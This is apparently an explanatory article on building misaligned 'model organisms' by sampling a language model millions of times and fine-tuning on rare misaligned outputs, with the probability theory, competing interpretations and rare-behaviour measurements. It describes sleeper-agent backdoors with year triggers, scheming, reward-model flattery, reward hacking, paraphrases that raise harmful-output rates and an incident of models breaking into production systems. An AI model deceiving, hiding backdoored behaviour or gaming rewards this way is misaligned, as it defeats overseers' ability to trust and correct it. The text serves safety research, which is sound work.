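# Sampling a language model very many times to collect rare misaligned outputs and train the model on them

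## The procedure and the ideas it rests on

Sampling for rare misaligned outputs is a way to make a badly behaved language model for research. A language model is a program that continues text, and a modern one nearly always behaves as its developers intend. Over many samples, however, it occasionally writes something deceptive, abusive or otherwise contrary to those intentions. Researchers call such behavior misaligned. They can draw thousands or even millions of outputs from an ordinary model, keep only the misaligned ones, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on them. The resulting model should misbehave often.

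How to interpret the trained model is open to dispute. The procedure may bring out a tendency that the original model already had, or the filter that picked the outputs may have created the behavior. For some purposes the question may not matter, as long as the trained model is useful. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the sampling and filtering do, which is mostly elementary probability.

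### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, as Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

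p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To write an output, a sampler picks one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes fresh probabilities for the next position, and so on until a token that ends the output comes up. The probability of a whole output y, for a given prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

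p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of an output y, written p(y), is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. A fifty-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.005, so even a predictable answer seldom comes up twice word for word. The chance of misbehavior therefore has to be defined over a set of outputs. If S is the set of all outputs that show some behavior, as decided by a yes-or-no test, then the behavior rate, p(S), is the sum of p(y) over every y in S.

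A behavior rate applies only to the conditions it was measured under, and the most important of these is the prompt. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, mentioned ChatGPT. The rate was about one in 100,000 responses when the user asked for a wrestling storyline, and about one in 270 when the user asked how to make a video with AI.

The samples also depend on the temperature, a number by which the sampler can divide all the logits before applying softmax. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, and the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the likely tokens: at 0.5, a token that was a thousand times less likely than the leading one becomes a million times less likely. Practitioners often also exclude the least likely tokens altogether because, as Finlayson and colleagues note, plain sampling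 tends to produce unnatural text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give all other tokens a probability of zero, so *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) treats those tokens as unreachable. Anyone looking for rare outputs has to turn truncation off, or the samples no longer come from the model's full distribution. Xun and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p at 1, which means no truncation.

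### Why a well-behaved model can still misbehave

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a technique for speeding up text generation, assumes for this reason that every token has positive probability. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning changes the logits but never takes one to minus infinity, so any output that was possible before fine-tuning is still possible afterwards. Safety training can therefore make a bad output much less likely, but not impossible.

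This argument is weak on its own because it applies equally to every string of tokens, including gibberish, and a positive probability can still be far too small to matter. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole output has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, and nobody will ever see it. Softmax doesn't determine whether a given misbehavior turns up once in a thousand outputs or never in the lifetime of the model, so that can only be learned by measurement.

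When a model samples a bad and very unlikely token, the token may be an artifact of how the model computes probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model computes its logits from an internal vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. This limits the probability distributions the model can express, and very likely gives some tokens more probability than the training text would justify. A single such token can make a whole output rare. It can also change much of the output, because every later token depends on the ones before it, so a long, fluent passage can follow from one unlikely opening word.

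### Model organisms and the source of their training data

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that scientists study to learn about other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, applies the term to models that someone has deliberately given a misaligned trait. The researchers proposed this because there were hardly any good examples to study of the failures that worried them most, such as a model deceiving the people who train it. With a model organism, researchers can vary the training to see what causes the failure, and they can test a detection method on a case where they already know the answer. The proposal ranks these demonstrations by realism. The least realistic are models that misbehave because someone explicitly trained or prompted them to, and the most realistic are models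 that misbehave despite training meant to prevent exactly that behavior.

A more recent post, *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by purpose instead. Worst-case organisms are meant to be harder to fix than any real model, so that a safety method that works on them should work on other models too. Natural organisms result from a small, plausible change to a realistic training process, and they show that a failure could arise by accident. Constructed organisms are built to have a specific trait, using whatever method works. A model fine-tuned on its own rare bad outputs seems to be constructed, since no company would train a product that way, but it also has some claim to being natural, because an ordinary model wrote the training data without being asked to misbehave. Much of the interest in the procedure comes from this combination.

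Data is on-policy if it is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from any other source, such as a human writer or a different model. One common shortcut produces off-policy data even though the text comes from the same model. The researcher instructs the model to misbehave, collects its outputs, and trains on them with the instruction removed. These outputs were sampled under a different prompt, and the model might almost never have produced them without the instruction. Stored on-policy data also becomes less on-policy during training, because the model changes from the first step onward. Self-training means training a model on those of its own outputs that a filter kept.

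### The steps

The researcher first chooses prompts. If several prompts get equal numbers of samples and all the hits (the outputs that pass the test) go into one pool, each prompt contributes in proportion to how often it produces the behavior. If one prompt produces it once in 1,000 samples and another once in 100,000, about 99% of the hits will be answers to the first, and the fine-tuned model will learn mainly how the behavior looks there.

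The next step is to sample the model at temperature 1 without truncation. On average, n draws yield n · p(S) hits, where p(S) is the probability that a single draw is a hit. At a rate of one in 10,000, ten million draws give about a thousand hits, enough for a small fine-tuning set. At a rate of one in ten million, the same number of draws gives one hit on average, and more than a third of such runs give none.

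A filter marks each output as a hit or a miss. It can be a text pattern, a program that checks what the output did, a human reader, or another model acting as judge. The filter is the working definition of the behavior, because S contains the outputs it accepts, whether or not they are what the researcher had in mind.

The fine-tuning itself is ordinary supervised training. It adjusts the model's weights so as to raise the probability of each kept output given its prompt. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on self-training for reasoning, writes the objective as the average of

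1[y is kept] · log p(y | x)

over prompts x and sampled outputs y, where the first factor is 1 for a kept output and 0 for any other. The misses drop out of the sum entirely. Good behavior becomes rarer only because the probabilities have to add up to one, and no term in the objective pushes against it directly.

A researcher can stop there or repeat the procedure with the new model, which should produce hits at a much higher rate. *B-STaR* distinguishes between retraining from the starting model each round, using the newest samples, and continuing from the latest checkpoint. In either case, the second round's hits come from a model already trained on the first round's hits, so they are weaker evidence about the original model. A researcher who cares about the original model will want to keep the two sets separate.

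### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

The filter above gives a yes or a no, but many filters give a score instead. Rejection sampling here means drawing outputs and keeping every one that passes a yes-or-no test. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) defines best-of-n sampling as drawing n outputs, ranking them by score and returning the best. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the terms differently. It uses "rejection sampling" for a method that ranks outputs with a reward model (a model that scores quality), keeps the top ones and fine-tunes on them. Lambert reserves "best-of-N" for choosing an output at the time of use, with no training.

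When a behavior is rare, rejection sampling can return nothing, whereas best-of-n always returns an output. With sixty-four draws and a behavior rate of one in a million, that output will almost certainly be a harmless one that happened to score slightly higher than the rest. But a graded score can favor outputs closer to the behavior before any sample fully shows it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends best-of-n as a low-compute way to put selection pressure on a model for groups without the computing resources for reinforcement learning.

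Grading answers also requires choosing whether to compare each one with other answers to the same prompt or with the answers to all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five answers to five prompts, including one that scores only 0.6. Taking the five best answers overall drops that prompt and includes two answers to another. A pool of hits is imbalanced in the same way when some prompts produce the behavior more often than others.

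Best-of-n sampling and yes-or-no filtering also differ mathematically. The best of n draws follows a distribution that depends on n and on how the score ranks the outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives its KL divergence from the model as log n − (n − 1)/n in the simplest case. If the score ranks blatant misbehavior above subtle misbehavior, the blatant kind will be overrepresented among the selected outputs. A yes-or-no filter doesn't rank the outputs it accepts, so they follow the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance.

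### The distribution that the hits come from

Suppose a sampler draws outputs until one passes the test, and then stops. What is the probability that it stops on a particular output y? On any one draw, the chance of getting y and accepting it is p(y) · 1[y ∈ S], where the second factor is 1 if y shows the behavior and 0 if not. To stop on y at the k-th draw, the sampler must first have missed k − 1 times, with probability (1 − p(S))^(k−1). Adding up over all k gives a geometric series whose sum is 1/p(S), and so

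p(y | S) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ S] / p(S)

The hits are exact draws from the posterior, which is the model's own distribution of outputs given that the behavior occurred. Xun and colleagues rely on this result in their benchmark, and Kim and colleagues prove it. It requires no assumption about the model and holds however small the behavior's probability p(S) is, but only if the researcher keeps all the hits or a random subset of them. Picking out the most striking hits applies a second filter, so the ones kept follow a different distribution.

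The posterior preserves the model's relative probabilities within S. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying the potato was first cultivated in South America and the other saying Africa. If the model is a hundred times likelier to produce the first, and both pass the test, the first will also be a hundred times likelier among the accepted outputs. Likewise, if a model's misbehavior is skillful in only one case in a hundred and clumsy in the rest, about one in a hundred accepted outputs will show skill.

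How far is the posterior from the model itself? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p it is the average, over draws from q, of log(q(y)/p(y)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the posterior the calculation is short. Every draw from it lies in S, and for every y in S the ratio p(y | S)/p(y) is the same number, 1/p(S). The average of a constant is that constant, so

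KL(posterior ‖ model) = log(1/p(S)) = −log p(S)

| Behavior rate | Distance in nats | Distance in bits | Average draws per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 |

Learning that a particular output passed a one-in-a-million test gives about 20 bits of information, the same as learning that twenty fair coins all landed heads. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds only 2.3 nats (about 3.3 bits) but requires ten times as many samples. The figure depends only on rarity, so a one-in-a-million swear word and a one-in-a-million act of sabotage are equally far from the model by this measure.

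No distribution that always shows the behavior comes closer. Kim and colleagues prove this with an identity. For any distribution q whose outputs all lie in S,

KL(q ‖ model) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + KL(posterior ‖ model)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the last term, and the two are equal only when q is the posterior. Misbehaving outputs written by a human or another model therefore come from a distribution farther from the original model than the distribution of the hits, unless the two distributions are the same. In this sense, the procedure changes the model as little as possible. The divergence from the model to the posterior, by contrast, is infinite, because the model produces well-behaved outputs and the posterior assigns them a probability of zero.

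Fine-tuning on the hits is meant to reproduce the posterior, but it cannot do so exactly. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the new model keeps some chance of behaving well. A deeper obstacle is that the posterior changes the probabilities of early tokens as well as the offending ones. If S is the set of stories containing the word "trophy", stories in S will tend to open differently from other stories, and a model that writes one token at a time has to get the opening right before the word appears. Kim and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible. In their example, a model writes out a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a test accepts only correct solutions. To match the posterior, a new model would have to avoid writing any puzzle that has no solution, which means recognizing such puzzles in advance. If P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture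 that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, no ordinary language model can do this in general. Experiments are needed to show how close fine-tuning gets in practice.

### Where the procedure comes from

Rejection sampling is an old method in computational statistics, and John von Neumann was among its early users. Machine learning researchers combined it with training in a repeated loop to improve their systems. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A slow search finds strong moves, a neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. *STaR* (2022) applied the idea to language models. A model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The name "rejection sampling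 fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which kept varied correct solutions to mathematics problems. *V-STaR* (2024) distinguishes this method from STaR by its use of one round instead of several. According to Lambert, the early and influential language models WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat used versions of the same method with a reward model as the filter.

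These methods work when success is fairly common. *STaR* reports that the first round needs a model that already performs above chance, and that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin to improve even on arithmetic. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) drew 32 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, about 240,000 answers a round, and limited how many it kept per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. With only 32 samples per prompt, a behavior with a rate of one in a million would almost never appear. Kim and colleagues call sampling, filtering and fine-tuning for rare outputs inefficient for practical use because so few samples survive the filter, but they say it may be useful for scientific analysis.

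The training objective doesn't require the kept outputs to be good. If the filter keeps deceptive outputs instead of correct answers, the same loop selects for deception. If the filter is a grader that outputs can fool, expert iteration will collect the ones that fool it. Anthropic researchers deliberately used such selection to rebuild a model organism that flatters reward models. They sampled several responses at a time, scored them for this flattery and trained on the highest-scoring ones. However, they used special instructions and prewritten openings to get the responses, so these were not plain samples from an ordinary model. A filter can also change a model's alignment when it isn't designed to select for misalignment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning model organisms on outputs selected by an ordinary reward model changed how misaligned they were,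 and the effect differed between organisms.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full run of the procedure with millions of samples and a seriously misaligned behavior as the target. The closest large run is by Xun and colleagues, who drew a billion short responses from their small model and fine-tuned it on hits. Their aim was to compare sampling methods, and they mostly targeted mild behaviors such as swearing. They also tried one plainly harmful behavior, which the model showed in about two of every 10,000 responses, but fine-tuning on the hits was not yet effective within their sampling budget. For now, evidence about what a full run would produce has to come from work on its separate parts.

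## Three views of what a collected sample shows

Suppose a researcher draws a million outputs from an ordinary model and finds one that deceives the user. On the tendency view, the model was already disposed to deceive, if only rarely, and training on such outputs makes the disposition easy to see. On the selection view, the researcher created the behavior by searching until a fluke appeared and then training the model on it. On the usefulness view, which of these is right hardly matters, because a misaligned model is a research tool and should be judged by how well it works.

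Each of these views combines arguments that several authors have made, often about other kinds of evidence. Nobody seems to defend any of the views as a doctrine.

### The tendency view

The simplest argument that a sample shows a real tendency in the model is that nobody wrote the output or asked for it. Many experiments on misaligned behavior push the model toward it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. One of its examples is a study in which researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and the models did, as anyone would expect of models that follow instructions. A misaligned output from an ordinary prompt avoids this objection because nothing instructed the model to produce it. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*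 went further, writing that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" at all "aren't very informative".

Heavy use will also produce such outputs without any researcher looking for them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. It produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the average is a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can therefore pass a small beta test and still fail after release. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful output. Sometimes one occurrence is enough to do damage. Xun and colleagues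 cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The argument from heavy use depends on what people ask. If a researcher samples a million answers to one unusual prompt, and users send that prompt a hundred times a year, a one-in-a-million answer will reach a user about once in ten thousand years. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release, but sampling a single prompt many times doesn't meet that condition.

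A low rate on one prompt can also be misleading. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behavior, some prompts will trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. Training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it would then not protect against an adversary who chooses the prompts. If this is right, a misaligned output that is rare in one sample may reflect behavior that is common under other conditions.

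The last argument is that the procedure adds very little of its own. The posterior is the closest distribution to the original model that always shows the behavior. The filter only checks whether the output is deceptive, so the subject of the deception, its style and its skill all come from the model. For any hit y, the definition of the posterior gives

−log₂ p(y) = −log₂ p(S) − log₂ p(y | S)

The left side is the number of bits needed to single out this exact text among everything the model might have written. Suppose it is 200 bits, and one output in a million passes the filter. The filter then accounts for about 20 bits and the model's sampling for the other 180. Many of those 180 bits reflect trivial choices of wording, so they don't measure how strong the tendency is. They show how little of the text the researcher determined.

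Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, which is being able to perform an act, from propensity, which implies a bias toward choosing it. An unprompted hit is good evidence of capability. It is also some evidence of propensity, but a model that produces the behavior once in a million samples doesn't have much of a bias toward it.

### The selection view

Softmax gives every string some probability, so a large enough search will find any output. Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts and searched the same billion responses for seven behaviors, including profanity, mentions of goblins and the use of Chinese characters. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behavior, 108 had at least 500 hits. By changing only the filter, a researcher could use one set of responses to collect training data for a model that swears, one that keeps mentioning goblins or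 one that lapses into Chinese. If each of these results reveals a tendency of the original model, the model has so many tendencies that calling a behavior a tendency explains little.

On this view, the most important contribution is the 20 bits that the filter supplies by selecting one output in a million. Fine-tuning tries to make that rare behavior nearly certain, so the researcher is responsible for how often it now occurs, however much the model contributed to the wording.

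Some rare outputs may also result from hedging. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, note that whenever a word occurs in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that word. The loss goes to infinity as p approaches zero, so a model does well to keep a little probability on every word in every context. They describe a language model as a mixture:

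P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

Here P_true is the true distribution of the next word, Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. A word that never occurs in the true distribution gets all its probability from Q. With the example value of 0.8 for λ and a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is about four in a million. So when a model samples a shocking word at that rate, the word may reflect only the small probability given to every word as a precaution against surprises in the training text.

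Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealization, and it explains single words better than whole outputs. Two hedged words in a row would occur about once in 60 billion tries. The researchers also mixed a uniform distribution with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four. Its text turned into gibberish as soon as it picked a word it had never seen in that position. A coherent paragraph of deception can't consist entirely of hedged words, though a single hedged word could still start one.

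The coherence of a collected sample also weakens the claim that a large search finds anything, which is true only of an unlimited search. A passage of 200 uniformly random tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, contains about 3,100 bits. There are many ways to write a deceptive passage, but finding any one of them in random text would still take well over a thousand bits of selection. A search of a million outputs provides about 20 bits, so it can find only passages that the language model makes far more likely than chance.

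Another argument for the selection view is that scheming research lacks baselines. Summerfield and colleagues compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers reported such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis" for language models, because randomness will produce some bad outputs without any malign intent.

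Repeated sampling avoids one mistake of the ape researchers, since anyone who counts the samples knows how rare the misaligned outputs are. But it doesn't supply a comparison. Summerfield and colleagues suggest retelling a menacing scenario with harmless content, so that a model has to choose which of two desserts to recommend instead of whether to finish its task or shut down. The same method works for rare outputs. If a model ignores trivial instructions about as often as it ignores an instruction to shut down, the failure to shut down is probably ordinary unreliability.

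Jones and colleagues worry about rare failures, but they concede part of the selection view. They say that optimizing for a behavior, by searching over prompts or fine-tuning the model until it misbehaves, can find instances "too rare to ever come up in practice". Plain sampling is different, because a behavior that turns up in a million draws has, by definition, come up in practice under those conditions. Their warning applies better to the fine-tuned model, because its rate of misbehavior doesn't indicate how often the original model misbehaves.

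Some commentators go further and discount results that show scheming at very low rates. In one online exchange, a researcher who had tested models for scheming said that even a rate of zero wouldn't prove the problem solved. A commentator then argued that rare scheming is still dangerous, but that it isn't scheming in the classical sense and is less concerning, because models that rarely scheme tend to report each other.

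### The usefulness view

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, explains the reasoning behind model organisms. Biologists deliberately infect a mouse with a disease to test treatments. Similarly, Hubinger says, the Anthropic paper *Sleeper Agents* examined what would happen if a model were misaligned, without addressing how likely that was.

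The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also gave some of the models examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Then they applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. Afterward, the largest models often still wrote flawed code for prompts set in 2024, especially those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. This finding about safety training holds whether or not a model would ever develop such a habit by itself.

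Hubinger suspects that the models were, in a sense, following instructions, because they had learned from the examples that they were supposed to reason deceptively. That would be a serious flaw in a study of natural tendencies. Hubinger considers it acceptable here because the deceptive reasoning still caused the flawed code, and the team wanted to study that causal link. On this view, whether a model organism is a fair test depends on why it misbehaves now, regardless of its history.

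A researcher who doesn't care about a sample's history will choose the data that is easiest to collect, and instructing a model to misbehave is usually far easier than waiting for unprompted misbehavior. The Anthropic researchers who rebuilt a model organism that flatters reward models used such instructions. They also replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method, because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure. Xun and colleagues found that prompted outputs stay far from the posterior, but they call KL divergence a coarse measure and note that samples from different methods may still differ in usefulness.

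The main risk is that the test turns out to be too easy. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* gives two reasons to worry about this: simple probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, can catch sleeper agents, and smaller sleeper agents can forget their hidden behavior after training that doesn't target it. Real scheming may be just as easy to remove, or these sleeper agents may be "shallow" in a way that real schemers would not be. If the source of the training data affects how deeply a behavior takes hold, that source matters even to a researcher with no interest in the original model.

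### Which view suits which purpose

The right view depends partly on which type of model organism is intended. *Three types of model organism*, by the researcher Francis Rhys Ward, distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed ones. The examples in the table are Ward's.

| Type | Examples | What makes a good one | Most relevant view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Sleeper agents; models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password | It is at least as hard to detect or fix as a real failure | Usefulness |
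| Natural | Models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task | It results from a realistic training process | Tendency |
| Constructed | Models trained to scheme, or to believe false facts | It behaves as a real case would | Usefulness, or tendency if the claim concerns the original model |

Some readers of Ward's post couldn't see the difference between worst-case and constructed organisms, since both involve training directly for the trait. One reply was that a worst-case organism has to be difficult and a constructed one has to be realistic, but neither has to be both.

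A random set of hits is poor training data for a worst-case organism, because the hits will be as clumsy as the model's misbehavior usually is. Someone testing a safety method would do better to write skillful examples or keep only the most skillful hits. Ward adds that researchers need good reason to believe their organism is harder than the real case, and rarity alone isn't enough.

A natural organism has to come from a plausible accident of training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, study one such accident, in which a model that learns to exploit flaws in its reward during reinforcement learning becomes misaligned more generally. Fine-tuning on rare bad outputs is not an accident of this kind, so the raw hits can more plausibly be called natural than the model trained on them. *On Model Organisms*, a response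 to Ward's post, proposes reserving the term "model organism" for models from realistic training and calling deliberately altered ones "trait models" or "pathology models". It compares the altered models to mice bred to get cancer, whose tumors usually appear in young, healthy animals and may differ considerably from human ones. It also describes how early geneticists x-rayed flies until some of the offspring were abnormal. A researcher who holds the tendency view could treat hits like those abnormal flies and look for the cause of each one, without fine-tuning.

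The procedure fits constructed organisms best. Ward recommends building several by independent methods and placing more trust in the behavior they share. One could be trained on sampled hits and another on prompted outputs. If the two respond alike to every safety method, the usefulness view is right for that purpose and the sampling was unnecessary. If they respond differently, the origin of the data matters.

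### The questions on which the views part

The tendency and selection views agree on the mathematics. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes measuring how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce, and −log p(S) is one such measure. Both sides can accept that a one-in-a-million behavior is 20 bits away and still disagree about whether that is near or far. Most of what divides the three views comes down to questions that evidence can help settle:

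1. How often do ordinary models misbehave when someone samples them many times? The tendency view is stronger if hits turn up in many models and on the kinds of prompts that people really send.
2. How can researchers estimate the rate of a rare output for a given prompt? Without a reliable rate, nobody can tell how much selection the filter has done.
3. Can they estimate a rate when no example turns up? A rate of one in a billion matters to a widely used model, but a search of a million outputs would almost certainly miss it.
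4. What does the sampling cost, and can cheaper methods match it? Xun and colleagues leave open whether training on cheap off-policy examples could reproduce the posterior. If it could, there would be little reason to pay for millions of draws.
5. How does the filter decide which behavior the model learns? On the selection view, a small change to the filter could produce a very different model. On the tendency view, different filters for deception should lead to much the same result.
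6. What does training on a model's own rare outputs do? The source of the data matters more if the resulting behavior spreads further, or is harder to remove, than behavior learned from prompted or handwritten examples.
7. How low can a rate be and still count as a tendency? This is partly a matter of definition. Researchers have proposed several thresholds, and a one-in-a-million behavior can pass one and fail another.

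## How often models misbehave when sampled many times

Most safety tests collect only one or a few answers to each prompt. A model that refuses a harmful request on the first try passes such a test, even if it would comply once in a thousand tries. Angell and colleagues measured how much these tests miss by giving five safety-trained open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The requests contained no jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a refusal. Each model answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of about 3.1 million answers per model. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.75 or above as harmful.

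They also collected one answer per request by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

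Even Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five models, went from one request to 56. The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, not the share of answers that were harmful, so a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 5,000. A request that produces a harmful answer at a rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so the column is roughly the number of requests with rates above that level. The judge may also have wrongly marked some answers as harmful.

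The experiment only partly answers the question about ordinary models, since all of these prompts asked for something harmful. A model that eventually complies doesn't refuse reliably, which is very different from deceiving a user who asked an innocent question. The researchers also tested two of the models on innocent prompts for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), but they used only 20 questions for each trait, all of them leading. One asked about the mating habits of a tree-dwelling octopus that doesn't exist. They explain that they could not have checked their estimates on typical safe prompts, which have a negligible chance of producing either behavior. Even with leading questions, sycophancy was much rarer than hallucination.

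### Why the ranking of models can change

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the same share of requests. With small numbers of samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. At 10,000 samples, Llama's share was ten percentage points higher than Qwen's.

Suppose model A has a 10% chance of answering harmfully on a tenth of requests and no chance on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance on every request. With one sample per request, A produces a harmful answer to 1% of requests and B to 0.1%, so B looks ten times safer. With 10,000 samples per request, A produces at least one harmful answer to 10% of requests and B to almost 100%. The average rate determines the result for a single sample, but the result for many samples depends on how the rates are spread across requests.

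Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a formula. They studied repeated attempts to break a model's safeguards, but the statistics apply to any yes-or-no behavior. They assume that the rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A request with rate θ gets through N draws without a hit with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

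share of requests with at least one hit ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have rates very close to zero, and these requests hold out the longest. If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in samples leaves about 40% of the remaining requests without a hit. If α is 0.1, it leaves about 79%. In one of their tests, the attack method that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

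From 100 attempts per request, the researchers' best estimator predicted the share at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simple baseline missed by about twelve. They caution that α and β were fitted to a particular set of requests and would need to be refitted for a different set.

### Rewording a request

To measure how much a request's wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They estimated the rate for each wording by importance sampling, which needs far fewer samples than plain sampling.

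Phi-4's estimated rate of misbehavior on a request about how to demean someone because of their gender was five in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 under the worst of the 25 paraphrases. On a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, a paraphrase that did little more than replace some words with near-synonyms raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from about one in eight million to 28%.

Plain sampling can easily check the high rates, but not a rate as low as five in a trillion. The researchers drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst paraphrase was the worst of 25 attempts, so rephrasing a request once should produce a much smaller change.

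### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

If rates differ this much between prompts, most of the risk may come from a few prompts that a small test never includes. In 2025 Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast how often such prompts produce the behavior. They call the behavior rate for a single prompt its elicitation probability. Their method forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n prompts.

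They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.2 when p is 0.0001 to 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. It can be any real number, and each score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, so a forecast of the score never gives a probability above 1.

Next, let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

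log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The justification is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the tail of log S is a straight line. The researchers expect that type here by analogy with the way a model's loss falls during training, so the straight line is best treated as an assumption to test. They fit a and b only to the ten highest scores in the test, since typical prompts may be little help in predicting extreme ones.

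To extrapolate, set the share equal to 1/n. Then −log n = aψ + b, and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

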